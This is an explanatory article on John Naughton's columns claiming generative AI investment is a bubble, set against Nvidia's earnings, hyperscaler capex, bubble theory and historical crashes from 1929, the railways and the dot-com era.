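# John Naughton on the AI investment bubble and the economics of generative AI

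## Who John Naughton is, and his columns on Nvidia

John Naughton is an Irish academic and journalist who writes the technology column of the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper. Since 2024 he has argued there that spending on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) is an investment bubble, and that it will burst. Such a bubble is a rise in asset prices or investment far beyond what later earnings can justify, and it usually ends in a sharp fall. His claim is about money, since AI systems can work well and still cost more to build than their users will ever pay.

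Naughton's background is in systems engineering, not economics, and he studies the history of the internet and its effect on society, according to his profile at CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre where he is a senior research fellow. He is also emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University, and he runs a fellowship programme for mid-career journalists at Wolfson College, Cambridge. His book *A Brief History of the Future* (2000) is a history of the internet, and *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg* (2012) sets out nine ideas for understanding it. In a 2013 interview with the University of Cambridge, he compared the web to printing in 1473, about two decades after Gutenberg, when nobody in Mainz could have guessed that the press would help to bring about the Reformation and modern science. So he expects new technology to change a great deal, even though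 he has doubts about AI spending. He lists himself on his website as an investor in technology start-ups.

He wrote the *Observer*'s television column before he turned to the internet, as a reviewer of his first book recalled in *Sex and drugs and serious thought* (Times Higher Education, 2000). Since 1997 he has also kept a blog, which began as a private notebook and is now public and sent out as a newsletter. Its name, Memex 1.1, comes from the engineer Vannevar Bush's idea of a machine that would link documents by association. Naughton uses the blog to introduce his columns and to comment on other writers. His columns from 2023 and 2024 are on the *Guardian*'s website, which carried the *Observer*'s articles while Guardian Media Group owned the paper. Later columns are on the *Observer*'s own website, which it got in April 2025 when it passed to Tortoise, a younger British news company,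 as Tobitt reported in *Tortoise plans for The Observer* (2025).

### The two columns

Naughton wrote about Nvidia, the Californian company whose chips most AI developers use, before he argued that AI investment was a bubble. In September 2023 he published *How savvy trillion-dollar chipmaker Nvidia is powering the AI goldrush*. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $13.5bn, at least $2bn more than Wall Street analysts had forecast. Its market value had already passed $1tn in May, and Naughton thought the sales explained that valuation "up to a point". But the speed of the company's rise puzzled him. Gamers had known Nvidia since 1998 for its Riva TNT graphics chip, but few other people had given it much thought.

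He explained this by comparing it to the California gold rush of the mid-nineteenth century, when few prospectors made fortunes but the merchants who sold them picks and shovels did well. In the AI rush, the tools are the A100 and the H100, two of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip on which developers train and run most AI models.

He wrote about the company again six months later in The Observer's *How did a small developer of graphics cards for gamers suddenly become ...* (2024), published online on 30 March 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given a speech to some 11,000 people in a San Jose sports arena, which Naughton watched with amusement and some respect for Huang. Nvidia's value had risen from $278bn in October 2022 to $2.3tn, more than eightfold in about seventeen months, and only Apple and Microsoft were worth more. Daniel (2024), in *Nvidia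 CEO crowns ‘whole new industry’ amid ‘tipping point’*, had reported in February that Nvidia had overtaken Google in value. Its quarterly revenue was $22.1bn, up 265% in a year.

Naughton wrote that Nvidia, in serving demanding gamers, found it had built a new kind of computer. In 2013 Huang decided that the same chips would suit machine learning, a decision Wall Street at first thought foolish. When machine learning took off, developers needed many GPUs and software to make them work together. Nvidia also had the software, called CUDA. Naughton described Huang as "virtually the only trader" with chips ready to sell. The newest was the Blackwell B200, which had 208bn transistors and would be sold in racks of 72. Naughton listed Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Tesla, Amazon and Dell among the companies waiting to buy. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are the main hyperscalers,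 the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Naughton concluded that the future works for Huang, but that whether it works for everyone else "remains to be seen".

The gold-rush comparison is unflattering to the firms in that queue because it likens them to the prospectors. Naughton does not, however, forecast a crash in either column.

### Why the seller earns first

Naughton mostly left readers to work out the economics of the comparison, which begin with the kind of arithmetic Nvidia's chips do. To draw one frame of a video game, a computer has to calculate the colours of millions of pixels, most of them independently of one another. Nvidia designed chips that do many such small calculations at the same time, whereas a conventional processor does them largely in sequence. Training a neural network, the type of program behind generative AI, consists mainly of multiplying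 large tables of numbers. That work can be split up in much the same way, so chips designed for games also worked well for AI.

CUDA is a larger obstacle to Nvidia's competitors than the speed of its chips. Naughton described it as a kind of operating system, but it is more exactly a programming platform, a set of tools and libraries for writing general-purpose software for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia released it in 2007, well before the 2013 decision in Naughton's story, and many researchers had been using it for years by the time AI laboratories wanted thousands of GPUs. A company that switched to a rival's cheaper, equally fast chip would save on hardware but would have to pay engineers to move and retest its software, and a company in a race does not want to lose that time. Nvidia can therefore charge high prices. In the quarter to October 2026, it reported a gross margin, the share of revenue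 left after the cost of making the goods, of 74.8%.

Nvidia also learns how much it has made on a sale before the buyer knows whether the purchase was profitable. Suppose a cloud company buys $100m of chips. The buyer records this as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets. In the AI industry, these are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Nvidia counts the $100m as revenue on delivery and, at the margin above, has about $75m left after production costs. The buyer spreads its $100m over the years it expects to use the chips, which comes to $20m a year over five years. It learns what its own customers will pay only during those years. If they bring in $10m a year after electricity and staff, the buyer will have lost $50m on the purchase by the end, while Nvidia's profit on the sale will not have changed since delivery.

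Buyers also don't need evidence of a return before they order. A company that waits for proof may lose the market to a competitor, so each has a reason to buy because the others are buying.

The comparison with the gold rush is inexact. A prospector who found nothing ran out of money and went home, whereas Alphabet or Microsoft can fund disappointing AI projects from advertising or software revenue for a long time, which prolongs Nvidia's good years. But Nvidia's margins of 75% attract competition despite the barrier of CUDA. Advanced Micro Devices sells rival GPUs, and Google designs its own AI chips. Nvidia also now invests heavily in the industry it supplies, a practice called circular financing, and *Nvidia almighty* (Axios, 2026) called it the industry's "supplier, banker and kingmaker". Unlike a merchant who only sold shovels, Nvidia stands to lose its investment if the companies it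 funds fail.

### What Nvidia earns and what its shares cost

The picks-and-shovels argument has held up very well as a description of who would make money first. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8bn, more than eight times the figure that startled analysts in 2023, and its profit after all costs and tax was $65.3bn. Both had roughly doubled in a year. Data centres supplied about 93% of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1bn, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's regulatory filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The same summary attributes $47.5bn to smaller AI cloud firms, industry and other businesses, whose purchases had almost tripled. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130bn for the following quarter, which is a week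 longer than usual, and a somewhat lower gross margin of 71–72%.

Nvidia's shares stood at a record in early October 2026, and the company was close to a market capitalisation of $6tn, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November in a scandal over an affair with a businesswoman whom press reports link to Chinese intelligence. The shares lost a third of their value in under two weeks, and fears spread that an AI bubble was bursting. Huang's reinstatement then sent them up 31.5% on 23 November (Condon, 2026, *Nvidia’s comeback bet*), adding about $1tn to the company's value that day (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*).

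On 4 December the shares fell more than 8% again. The Associated Press, in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), mentioned the scrutiny of Huang but put more weight on doubts about whether AI can produce enough profit to justify the spending on chips and data centres. A report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was behind its internal revenue targets had added to those doubts. Because swings like these reflect opinions about Huang as well as about AI, they are weak evidence for or against a bubble.

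A steadier measure is the price-to-earnings ratio, which divides a company's market capitalisation by its annual profit. It is the number of years of present profit that a buyer of the whole company would pay for. During trading on 4 December the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), put Nvidia's market capitalisation at $3.30tn. Annualising the latest profit means multiplying it by four:

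$65.3bn × 4 = $261.2bn

$3,300bn ÷ $261.2bn ≈ 12.6

Calculated per share, the ratio is 12.7, which is the price of $136.81 divided by four times the quarterly earnings of $2.70. Analysts more often use the profit of the past four quarters, which would give a higher ratio because Nvidia's profit has been growing. In early October, Nvidia's market value of almost $6tn was about 25 times its annualized profit, based on the previous quarter's $59.7bn.

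The $65.3bn profit figure could still change. On 4 December Nvidia missed the deadline for its full quarterly report because it had found weaknesses in its internal financial controls, and it is re-examining certain chip shipments in Taiwan and how it accounted for them, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The company has also said that an audit of those controls by the accountants PwC no longer holds, as Dina reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026). Only an enormous revision, however, would alter the comparison that follows.

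People who suspect a bubble often compare Nvidia to Cisco, which supplied the dot-com boom with the equipment that directs internet traffic. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a news report that Cisco's shares rose more than a thousandfold between 1990 and 2000, when it was briefly the world's most valuable company. At its peak in March 2000, Cisco's market capitalisation was roughly $550bn, about 200 times the $2.7bn or so it earned in the financial year that ended that July. Cisco's profits had to multiply many times over to justify that price, whereas Nvidia's need to last about thirteen years at their present level to justify a price of $3.3tn. Nvidia's revenue has also grown far faster than its market capitalisation, which was 26 times annualised revenue in March 2024 and is now about seven times.

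Nvidia's low price-earnings ratio is a good argument against the view that its shares are wildly overpriced. It is a much weaker argument against Naughton's later thesis, because Nvidia's profit comes from its customers' capital spending. If the customers are spending more than they can recover, that profit is a product of the bubble, and the shares will look cheap relative to it for as long as the bubble lasts. If quarterly profit fell back to the $31.9bn of a year earlier, the ratio at the same share price would be 26. If revenue fell back to the $22.1bn that Naughton reported in 2024, with today's profit margin, the ratio would be about 66. Shares in makers of ships or memory chips often look cheapest at the top of the cycle because investors do not expect the profits to last. Nvidia's low ratio may likewise mean that many shareholders already partly agree with the sceptics.

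Nvidia's profits could drop even if AI doesn't fail, because its sales depend on its customers' growth and would fall if that growth paused. For example, a cloud company might own 100,000 GPUs and buy 50,000 more in a year. If it then decides that 150,000 are enough, it needs only replacements, perhaps 30,000 a year if each chip lasts five years. Nvidia's sales to it would fall by 40%, even though the company would be using more AI than ever.

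Nvidia's supply commitments, the purchases it has agreed to make from its suppliers, rose in one quarter from $279bn to $390bn, more than three times its yearly production costs at the October rate. These commitments help it fill orders while demand holds but become a burden if orders stop. Cisco had this problem in 2001, when telephone and internet companies cut their spending. It wrote off about $2.2bn of unsold stock and parts, and in one quarter lost about as much as it had earned in its entire 2000 financial year.

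## The April 2024 column: is AI a bubble, and where are the returns?

After the March 2024 column on Nvidia, a reader asked Naughton whether AI was in a bubble and how anyone would know. He answered two weeks later in *From boom to burst, the AI bubble is only heading in one direction* (The Guardian, 2024). He had asked an AI system and ended up at Investopedia, a financial reference site, whose *5 Stages of A Bubble* lists displacement, boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic. Naughton thought AI had reached euphoria and that profit-taking and panic would follow.

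### The five stages

Displacement is the event that persuades investors the world has changed. Naughton wrote that for AI it was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He compared it to the arrival of Mosaic in 1993, the web browser that showed people what the internet was for. Two years later, the flotation of its successor, Netscape, set off the dot-com boom.

In the boom, competitors rush in because they fear missing out. Microsoft had quietly invested in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, let slip that he wanted to make Google "dance". Google then released its own chatbot, Bard, before it was ready. Start-ups began to build products on the big companies' models, with money from venture capitalists and technology companies, including Nvidia.

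Naughton saw euphoria in the size of the sums under discussion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking of raising $7tn, and OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100bn supercomputer called Stargate. Naughton thought both plans rested on faith that enough data and computing power would produce a superintelligent machine.

Profit-taking is the stage at which shrewd investors sell. Naughton's main economic claim was that only the companies that built the hardware were making real money from AI yet. He wrote that there were therefore few profits to take unless you owned shares in Nvidia or the technology giants. This confuses a company's profits with the gains investors make by selling its shares. An early investor in OpenAI can sell at a large gain while OpenAI loses money, and in October 2025 its current and former staff sold $6.6bn of shares at a price that valued the company at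 $500bn.

Naughton thought the panic was still to come. He suggested that it might start when governments or shareholders tired of letting giant companies spend investors' money unchecked, or when the public decided that data centres did too much environmental harm. He was sure the bubble would burst, because "nothing grows exponentially for ever", but he did not say which of these would cause it or when.

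### Where the stages come from

Morningstar, an investment research company, traces the five stages to the economist Hyman Minsky's *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (1986), where they describe a credit cycle. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger had already based his *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978) on Minsky's earlier work. Both men put debt at the centre of their explanations. Rising prices make banks willing to lend against an asset, and the borrowed money pushes its price up further. Eventually some borrowers can repay only if the price keeps rising. When it stalls they have to sell, which lowers the price and forces other borrowers to sell too.

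Naughton's column leaves out debt, but without debt, euphoria is much less certain to turn into panic. In 2024 the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with profits from other businesses, and a company with no loan to repay can wait out a bad year. The industry has borrowed far more since then, so Minsky's mechanism, which depends on debt, fits AI better now than it did when Naughton applied the stages.

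Another problem with the stages is that Kindleberger studied manias that had ended in crashes. A boom that declines gradually may also begin with a displacement and pass through euphoria, so we cannot tell from those stages which kind of boom AI is. Quinn and Turner, in *Boom and Bust*, adopt Kindleberger's definition of a bubble as a long upward movement in price that then implodes. By that definition, nobody can be certain of a bubble until it is over. They also quote the financial economist Eugene Fama, who considers the word "bubble" meaningless because nobody has formally defined it.

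Larger samples can have the same flaw. According to Evidence Investor, Greenwood and Stolborg examined 5,306 boom-bust episodes in individual shares over 43 years and concluded that bubbles do not become obvious before they burst. But they included a share only if it later lost at least half its value within 24 months, so their results describe crashes but can't be used to estimate how likely a boom is to end in one.

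To judge how likely a boom is to end in a crash, we also need to count the booms that didn't. *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, found 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled in two years. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. A boom of that size is a serious warning, but on that record the odds of a crash are closer to even than to Naughton's certainty.

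### Growth that stops, and a forecast without a date

Naughton's remark about exponential growth is true, but it implies only that growth will slow. Mobile phone sales stopped growing without a general collapse of phone companies. To argue that a slowdown will lead to a crash, he also needs the premise that investors have already priced in continued growth.

A standard valuation formula shows why that premise matters so much. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, investors want a return of 10% a year, and they expect the payment to grow by 6% a year indefinitely. The share is worth the payment divided by the difference between the two rates:

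$1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.06) = $25

If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, the price falls by a third, to $1 ÷ 0.06, or about $16.67, even though the payments are still rising. So a slowdown can cause a crash if investors don't expect it. Nvidia's share price in March 2024 made sense only if its sales grew enormously, which they did.

The missing date is a bigger weakness, because a year without a crash can't disprove a forecast that a bubble will burst "at some stage". Naughton's defenders can reply that earlier bubbles also lasted long after the first warnings. The economist Robert Shiller warned Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, about irrational share prices in December 1996, and the market did not peak until March 2000. The same interval from Naughton's column would end in July 2027.

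But Shiller's case also shows that such a warning is hard to act on. According to Schwab's *What Is a Market Bubble?*, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about half its value after 2000, but even at its lowest it was above its level on the day of Shiller's warning. The index closed at 7,297 on 4 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), more than 40% above its level when Naughton's column appeared. Even if Naughton is right about the crash, a reader who sold in April 2024 could regret it.

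Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, of the University of Maryland, offer a better answer to the reader who asked how we would know. For *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) they studied 58 technologies, including some, such as the laser, that became big businesses without a bubble. They looked for four conditions:

- uncertainty about how the technology will make money, and for whom
- "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology
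- inexperienced investors who are able to buy in
- a persuasive story about what the technology will do

An observer can check all four before any crash, which is their advantage over the five stages. In April 2024, AI had a persuasive story and plenty of uncertainty, and amateurs could trade shares on their phones. Pure plays were scarcer then, since OpenAI and Anthropic were private and most of the large listed companies had other businesses. That changed when CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, floated in March 2025 and Anthropic followed in November 2026. Goldfarb said in 2025 that AI scored eight on their zero-to-eight scale. The scoring takes a good deal of judgement, and a high score doesn't predict when a crash will happen or how large it will be. Still, the score supports Naughton's conclusion independently of his reasoning.

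### What the spending has to earn

The hyperscalers' capex has grown far beyond the level that alarmed Naughton. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported spending roughly $250bn in 2024 and $410bn in 2025, including leased equipment. Some of that went on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Cahn (2026) reports in *AI's $1.5T Question* that most forecasts of hyperscalers' data-centre spending in 2026 are around $750bn. Altman's $7tn is still far out of reach, but at that rate the hyperscalers would spend the price of the $100bn supercomputer in about seven weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in March that capex was on course to take a larger share of sales than in the dot-com years, and quoted the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who expects the industry to "trip and run out of money" one day.

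In June 2024, two months after Naughton's column, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published *AI’s $600B Question*, in which he worked out how much revenue would justify such spending. He began with Nvidia's expected annualised revenue, about $150bn. He doubled it because chips are only half the cost of a data centre, with the rest going on buildings, energy and backup generators. He then doubled it again so that the businesses using the chips could keep a gross margin of 50%, which brought the total to $600bn. Even after making generous guesses about what Google, Microsoft and others might earn from AI, he still found a gap of $500bn.

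His July 2026 update put the figure at $1.5tn. Nvidia has since reported data-centre revenue of $107.6bn for the quarter to October, and the same steps now give:

$107.6bn × 4 = $430.4bn a year

$430.4bn × 2 = $860.8bn for whole data centres

$860.8bn × 2 ≈ $1.72tn of revenue from customers

Cahn normally uses the forecast for the coming quarter. That would raise the total to about $1.8tn, after removing that quarter's extra week and assuming the data-centre share is unchanged.

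Cahn describes these sums as the revenue that one year's capex must bring in over the equipment's lifetime, though readers often take them for a yearly target. If the equipment lasts five years, $1.72tn becomes $344bn a year, and if it lasts three, $574bn. In 2024 Cahn expected the equipment to have a short life, since each new generation of chips makes the last one less valuable. He also doubted that owners could keep prices up, because computing sold by the hour is much the same from any supplier and new suppliers kept arriving.

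Spreading the cost helps less than it seems to, because the companies buy more equipment every year. Cahn's estimates since ChatGPT's launch add up to about $3tn, or $600bn a year over five years. Even if spending stayed at the October 2026 rate, after five years the owners would be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once, and the yearly requirement would be back at $1.72tn.

The final doubling is the most debatable step, since it sets a target for a good profit. Customers would need to pay only $861bn for the industry to recover its capex, not counting the running costs that the first doubling leaves out. Some returns also never appear as AI revenue. Meta, for instance, uses its chips partly to choose which adverts and posts people see. But Cahn warns that his method increasingly understates spending, because it leaves out chips made by companies other than Nvidia and the soaring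 price of memory.

### What AI companies earn

Naughton's claim that only hardware makers were making real money was fair in April 2024. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $3.4bn that June, less than 1% of Cahn's $600bn. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI expected to lose about $5bn that year.

His claim is out of date on revenue. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100bn by July 2026. Skilled forecasters had expected $90bn by the end of the year. Cahn repeats a rumour that Anthropic alone had reached $60bn, and says AI coding tools have opened a clearer route to paying for the data centres. The gap in dollars has widened since 2024, but revenue has risen from under 1% of Cahn's figure to nearly 7%. The two companies' revenue was about a sixth of the $600bn a year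 needed for everything bought since ChatGPT. The true share is higher because other firms sell AI too, but adding all the cloud companies' AI sales would count some revenue twice, since much of that money comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Profit is harder to judge than revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that an AI company can lose money even when each of its models is profitable. If a model costs $1bn to train and earns $2bn the following year, while the company spends $10bn training its successor, the accounts for that year show a loss of $8bn, even though the first model earned twice its training cost. This defence is reasonable as long as each new model earns back its cost. If growth stopped, however, the company would have just paid for its most expensive model, with only the previous model's revenue to cover it. A slowdown of the kind Naughton predicted would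 therefore hurt an AI developer much more than an ordinary software company.

Investors have so far accepted the bet. Anthropic floated on 19 November 2026 and sold about $81bn of shares, the largest flotation on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75tn, or 29 times the revenue rumoured in July, compared with about seven times revenue for Nvidia. Anthropic's sales have probably grown since July, which would lower its ratio, but its price still depends on a lot more growth. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it on 4 December.

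The report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets came the same day and hurt the shares of SoftBank, an early investor. They had been up 15% in Tokyo but finished the day down 7%, according to the Associated Press. The report matters because the spending plans are based on those ambitious targets. It doesn't show that demand has stopped, since a company can miss an ambitious target and still be growing fast.

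Naughton predicted in October 2025 that chatbots would turn to advertising. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, in February 2026, for Americans on the free and cheapest paid versions. Anthropic said that month that Claude would stay free of adverts. Advertising alone can't close the gap at the rates other companies achieve. Meta's revenue in 2024 came to about $50 for each person who used its services daily. A chatbot that earned as much from each of a billion users would make $50bn a year, about a seventh of the $344bn needed for one year's equipment.

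### Was autumn 2026 the panic?

Technology shares fell twice in 2026, for nearly opposite reasons. Early in the year, investors who expected AI to succeed sold shares in software companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, fearing that AI agents would do the same work more cheaply. Those shares fell by more than 20%.

The autumn fall was closer to what Naughton had in mind. Nvidia's shares nearly halved after their record on 6 October, and the S&P 500 dropped more than 11% below its peak. AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) attributed the slide mainly to worries that AI would not produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. That matches shareholders losing patience, one of Naughton's three triggers.

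But the worst days had more specific causes. Nvidia fell 13% on 12 November, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive (AFP, *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, 2026). It fell another 14% on 20 November, after news that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, was examining its accounts. The inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges, according to Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, called that week's loss of market value the largest on record for any company. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December, which put further pressure on shares. Higher rates lower the value of shares even when nobody changes their mind about AI. In the earlier example,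 raising the required return from 10% to 11% cuts the price from $25 to $20.

By 1 December the S&P 500 had recovered to within 5.3% of its record, while Nvidia was still down by about a third. AI shares fell again on 4 December. CoreWeave lost 12% during the day, and Oracle, a large builder of AI data centres, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. An hour before the close, more companies in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen, so investors were selling AI shares rather than leaving the stock market as a whole.

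In a panic as Kindleberger describes it, sellers need cash at almost any price and new money disappears. Anthropic raised its $81bn the day before Nvidia's 14% fall, and Nvidia's customers were still ordering enough for it to forecast record sales. The autumn therefore looks more like profit-taking than panic, but it is too early to rule panic out. In *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, Klement uses Greenwood and Stolborg's data to show that about a quarter of bubble shares take more than a year after their peak to lose half their value. Nvidia's peak was only two months old.

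## The October 2025 column: 1929, the dot-com crash and the railways

Eighteen months after the five-stages column, Naughton wrote about the history of crashes in *Is the AI bubble history repeating itself? Ask a chatbot*. He reprinted its opening on Memex 1.1 on 20 October 2025. The column begins with *The Great Crash 1929* by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, from which Naughton took the idea that the people in every speculative bubble believe they can get rich with little or no work. Galbraith kept revising the book because he thought crashes recur as the memory of the last one fades. Naughton then turned "in that spirit" to the AI bubble and "the crash that will follow when it bursts".

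Galbraith's remark about work describes people who buy shares to sell them at a higher price. In 1929 many of them did this with borrowed money. Someone who put $25 of savings and $75 of borrowed money into shares would lose all the savings if prices fell by a quarter, and the broker would sell the shares before then unless the customer put in more cash. Brokers' loans rose from about $3.5bn at the end of 1927 to more than $7bn in the summer of 1929. The Dow Jones index then lost 89% of its value in under three years and did not regain its 1929 peak until 1954.

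That description fits some buyers of AI shares, but it fits the hyperscalers poorly because they are building data centres they intend to run for years. Technology executives like to distinguish a "good" industrial bubble of this kind from a "bad" financial one. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, thought both were probably under way. Galbraith's later list of warning signs covers more of the AI boom. *The Big Bubble Debate* (2025), a blog post, summarises the signs as too much debt on too few solid assets, old financial ideas presented as new, and a very confident younger generation in love with a technology.

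He wrote that nobody "knew or now knows when depressions are due or overdue", a line that heads another blog post, *The Good Bubble* (2026). The opening of Naughton's column gives no date either.

### How far a crash would spread

On 15 October, Naughton's blog recommended *Beware the Oligarchs' Two Bubbles* by Robert Reich, a former American labour secretary. Reich feared something like the Depression that followed the crash of 1929. He argued that the money going into AI and cryptocurrencies was propping up the American stock market and hiding the damage from Donald Trump's tariffs and mass dismissals. When the bubbles burst, he expected millions of people to lose savings and jobs. Naughton said he didn't know about crypto, but that the AI bubble looked to him "like the real deal".

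One statistic from that summer seems to support Reich. The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *The AI economy is full of financial gimmicks*, quotes a claim that AI infrastructure had added more to American growth over two quarters than all consumer spending. This is possible even though AI is a small part of the economy. Suppose that in a $100 economy, consumers spend $68 and AI companies spend 80 cents on data centres. If consumers then spend 30 cents more and AI companies spend 40 cents more, AI has contributed more to growth, though its spending is still less than a fiftieth of consumer spending. If the AI companies spend the same amount the following year, they contribute nothing to growth. So a pause in building could slow the economy noticeably, but would not by itself cause a depression. The loss to the American economy would also be smaller than the spending suggests, because many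 of the chips are imported.

Whether a crash spreads further depends largely on who lent the money, and on this point the British railways are a better guide than 1929. Naughton wrote on 10 October that he kept looking for ways to put the AI bubble in historical context, and that the writer Dave Birch had "come up with the goods, or at least some of them". Birch traces the railways' history from the Liverpool and Manchester line of 1830 to the crash of 1866, which he blames on banks that had lent to railway companies unable to repay. Overend, Gurney, a large London bank, suspended payments on 10 May 1866. About 200 other companies collapsed with it, and the government had to relax the law that tied banknotes to gold. The bank's directors were tried for fraud, but the judge thought they had been foolish rather than criminal.

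Overend had taken deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and put the money into ventures that would take years to pay off, if they ever did. *Bagehot's bubble failure*, a paper on the period, treats the bank's collapse as one side effect of the huge flow of money into the railways. Railway shares fell again in 1867, when directors went to ask Benjamin Disraeli, then chancellor, to nationalise their companies.

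The passage Naughton quoted from Birch doesn't mention the more famous railway mania of the 1840s. Investors then could buy a share with a 10% deposit and pay the rest as construction went on, according to the newsletter Ignore Previous Directions. A buyer might put down £10 on a £100 share. If the share was worth only £80 when fully paid, the buyer had lost £20, twice the deposit, and still owed the remaining £90 unless someone else took on the debt. Parliament passed 263 railway acts in 1846 alone. By 1850 railway shares had fallen 66%, and about a third of the new companies had failed or never built their lines, according to the blog Just a Tourist.

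Even so, the economic historian William Quinn told Tim Harford (2025), for *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that a bubble does limited harm when it bursts if the banks have stayed out of it, as they did in the 1840s. On that reasoning, the AI industry's growing use of debt since 2024 matters more to the public than the price of Nvidia's shares. The lending boom that ended in 1873 shows the danger of reckless credit. As Edwards (2026) recounts in *The year the bubble burst*, careless lending began with railways, spread to land and foreign governments, and ended in waves of bank failures.

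The AI boom is still smaller than the largest railway booms. Roberts, in *AI and the railway mania*, compares spending on AI data centres, at 1.2% of American GDP, with railway investment that eventually reached 6%. The hyperscalers are forecast to spend roughly $750bn in 2026, which would be over 2% if they spent it all in the United States, but they spend some of it abroad.

### Three accounts of the dot-com crash

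On 17 October Naughton recommended a second essay by Karpf, *It's Giving Enron*, as an "interesting way of thinking about the AI bubble we're in". Karpf argues that people draw different lessons from the dot-com crash because they remember different parts of it. Some remember overvalued start-ups, others the telephone and cable companies that laid too much fibre, and others Enron.

The start-up story is about Pets.com, which floated in February 2000 and closed that November. The Nasdaq, the American index with the most technology companies, rose fivefold from July 1995 to March 2000, then lost 78% by October 2002. It took 15 years to regain its peak. Between the release of ChatGPT and Naughton's column, the same index doubled. Karpf's example of a modern Pets.com is Thinking Machines, an AI start-up whose investors paid $2bn for a sixth of the company, valuing it at $12bn before it had a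 product or revenue.

Karpf says Sam Altman accepts this version of the story because it allows OpenAI to be the Amazon of the AI boom. But even Amazon, one of the winners, saw its shares fall by more than 90% in the crash. Krugman (2025) argues in *Technology Bubbles* that enthusiasts can be right about a technology's importance even when the businesses that pioneer it fail to profit.

During the telecoms boom, companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing spent heavily on fibre-optic cable because they badly overestimated demand. According to Bloomberg's *'I Believe It's a Bubble'* (2025), the technology writer George Gilder was still predicting in late 2000 that fibre would transform culture and politics more than computers had. A popular claim in the industry was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was roughly doubling every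 year. Over two years, the claim implied that traffic would grow to about 157 times its original level, while the actual growth was about fourfold. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of American long-distance fibre in use at 5% or less.

AI data centres were not sitting idle like this when Naughton wrote. The hyperscalers said in late 2025 that customers wanted more computing than they could supply, and Microsoft's finance chief said the company was short of space and power for its chips. This is the best reason to doubt the telecoms comparison. Karpf replies that telecoms companies had real customers too. He also doubts that people who pay between nothing and $20 a month can cover the cost of construction, but this ignores what businesses pay. He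 weakens his case by putting AI capex at about 40% of American economic activity, a figure that could only make sense as a share of growth.

### Circular financing and Enron

Naughton liked the third story best. He called the Enron angle "really original" and thought it helped explain the "strange new incestuous relationships" between technology companies and chip makers. Karpf was referring to two deals from the autumn of 2025. Nvidia said it would invest up to $100bn in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's products. OpenAI also agreed to buy $78bn of chips from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and would receive about 10% of AMD in return.

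The Nvidia plan was to pay in stages as OpenAI's data centres opened. Suppose Nvidia pays a first $10bn and OpenAI spends all of it on chips:

1. Nvidia hands over $10bn and receives OpenAI shares priced at $10bn.
2. OpenAI sends the $10bn back and receives the chips.
3. Nvidia records $10bn of revenue. At a gross margin of 75% the chips cost $2.5bn to make, so it also records a gross profit of $7.5bn.
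4. Nvidia has $2.5bn less cash than when it started, and it owns the shares.

If OpenAI prospers, Nvidia will have bought a valuable stake very cheaply. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia will write off the $10bn and will have lost $2.5bn overall, before tax. But Nvidia reports the profit first and the loss perhaps years later, and in the meantime its sales look like evidence that customers want its chips. OpenAI does end up with working chips it didn't have before, so Karpf goes too far in writing that two companies passing $100bn back and forth have a net effect of zero. But the sales don't show whether anyone would have bought those chips with their own money.

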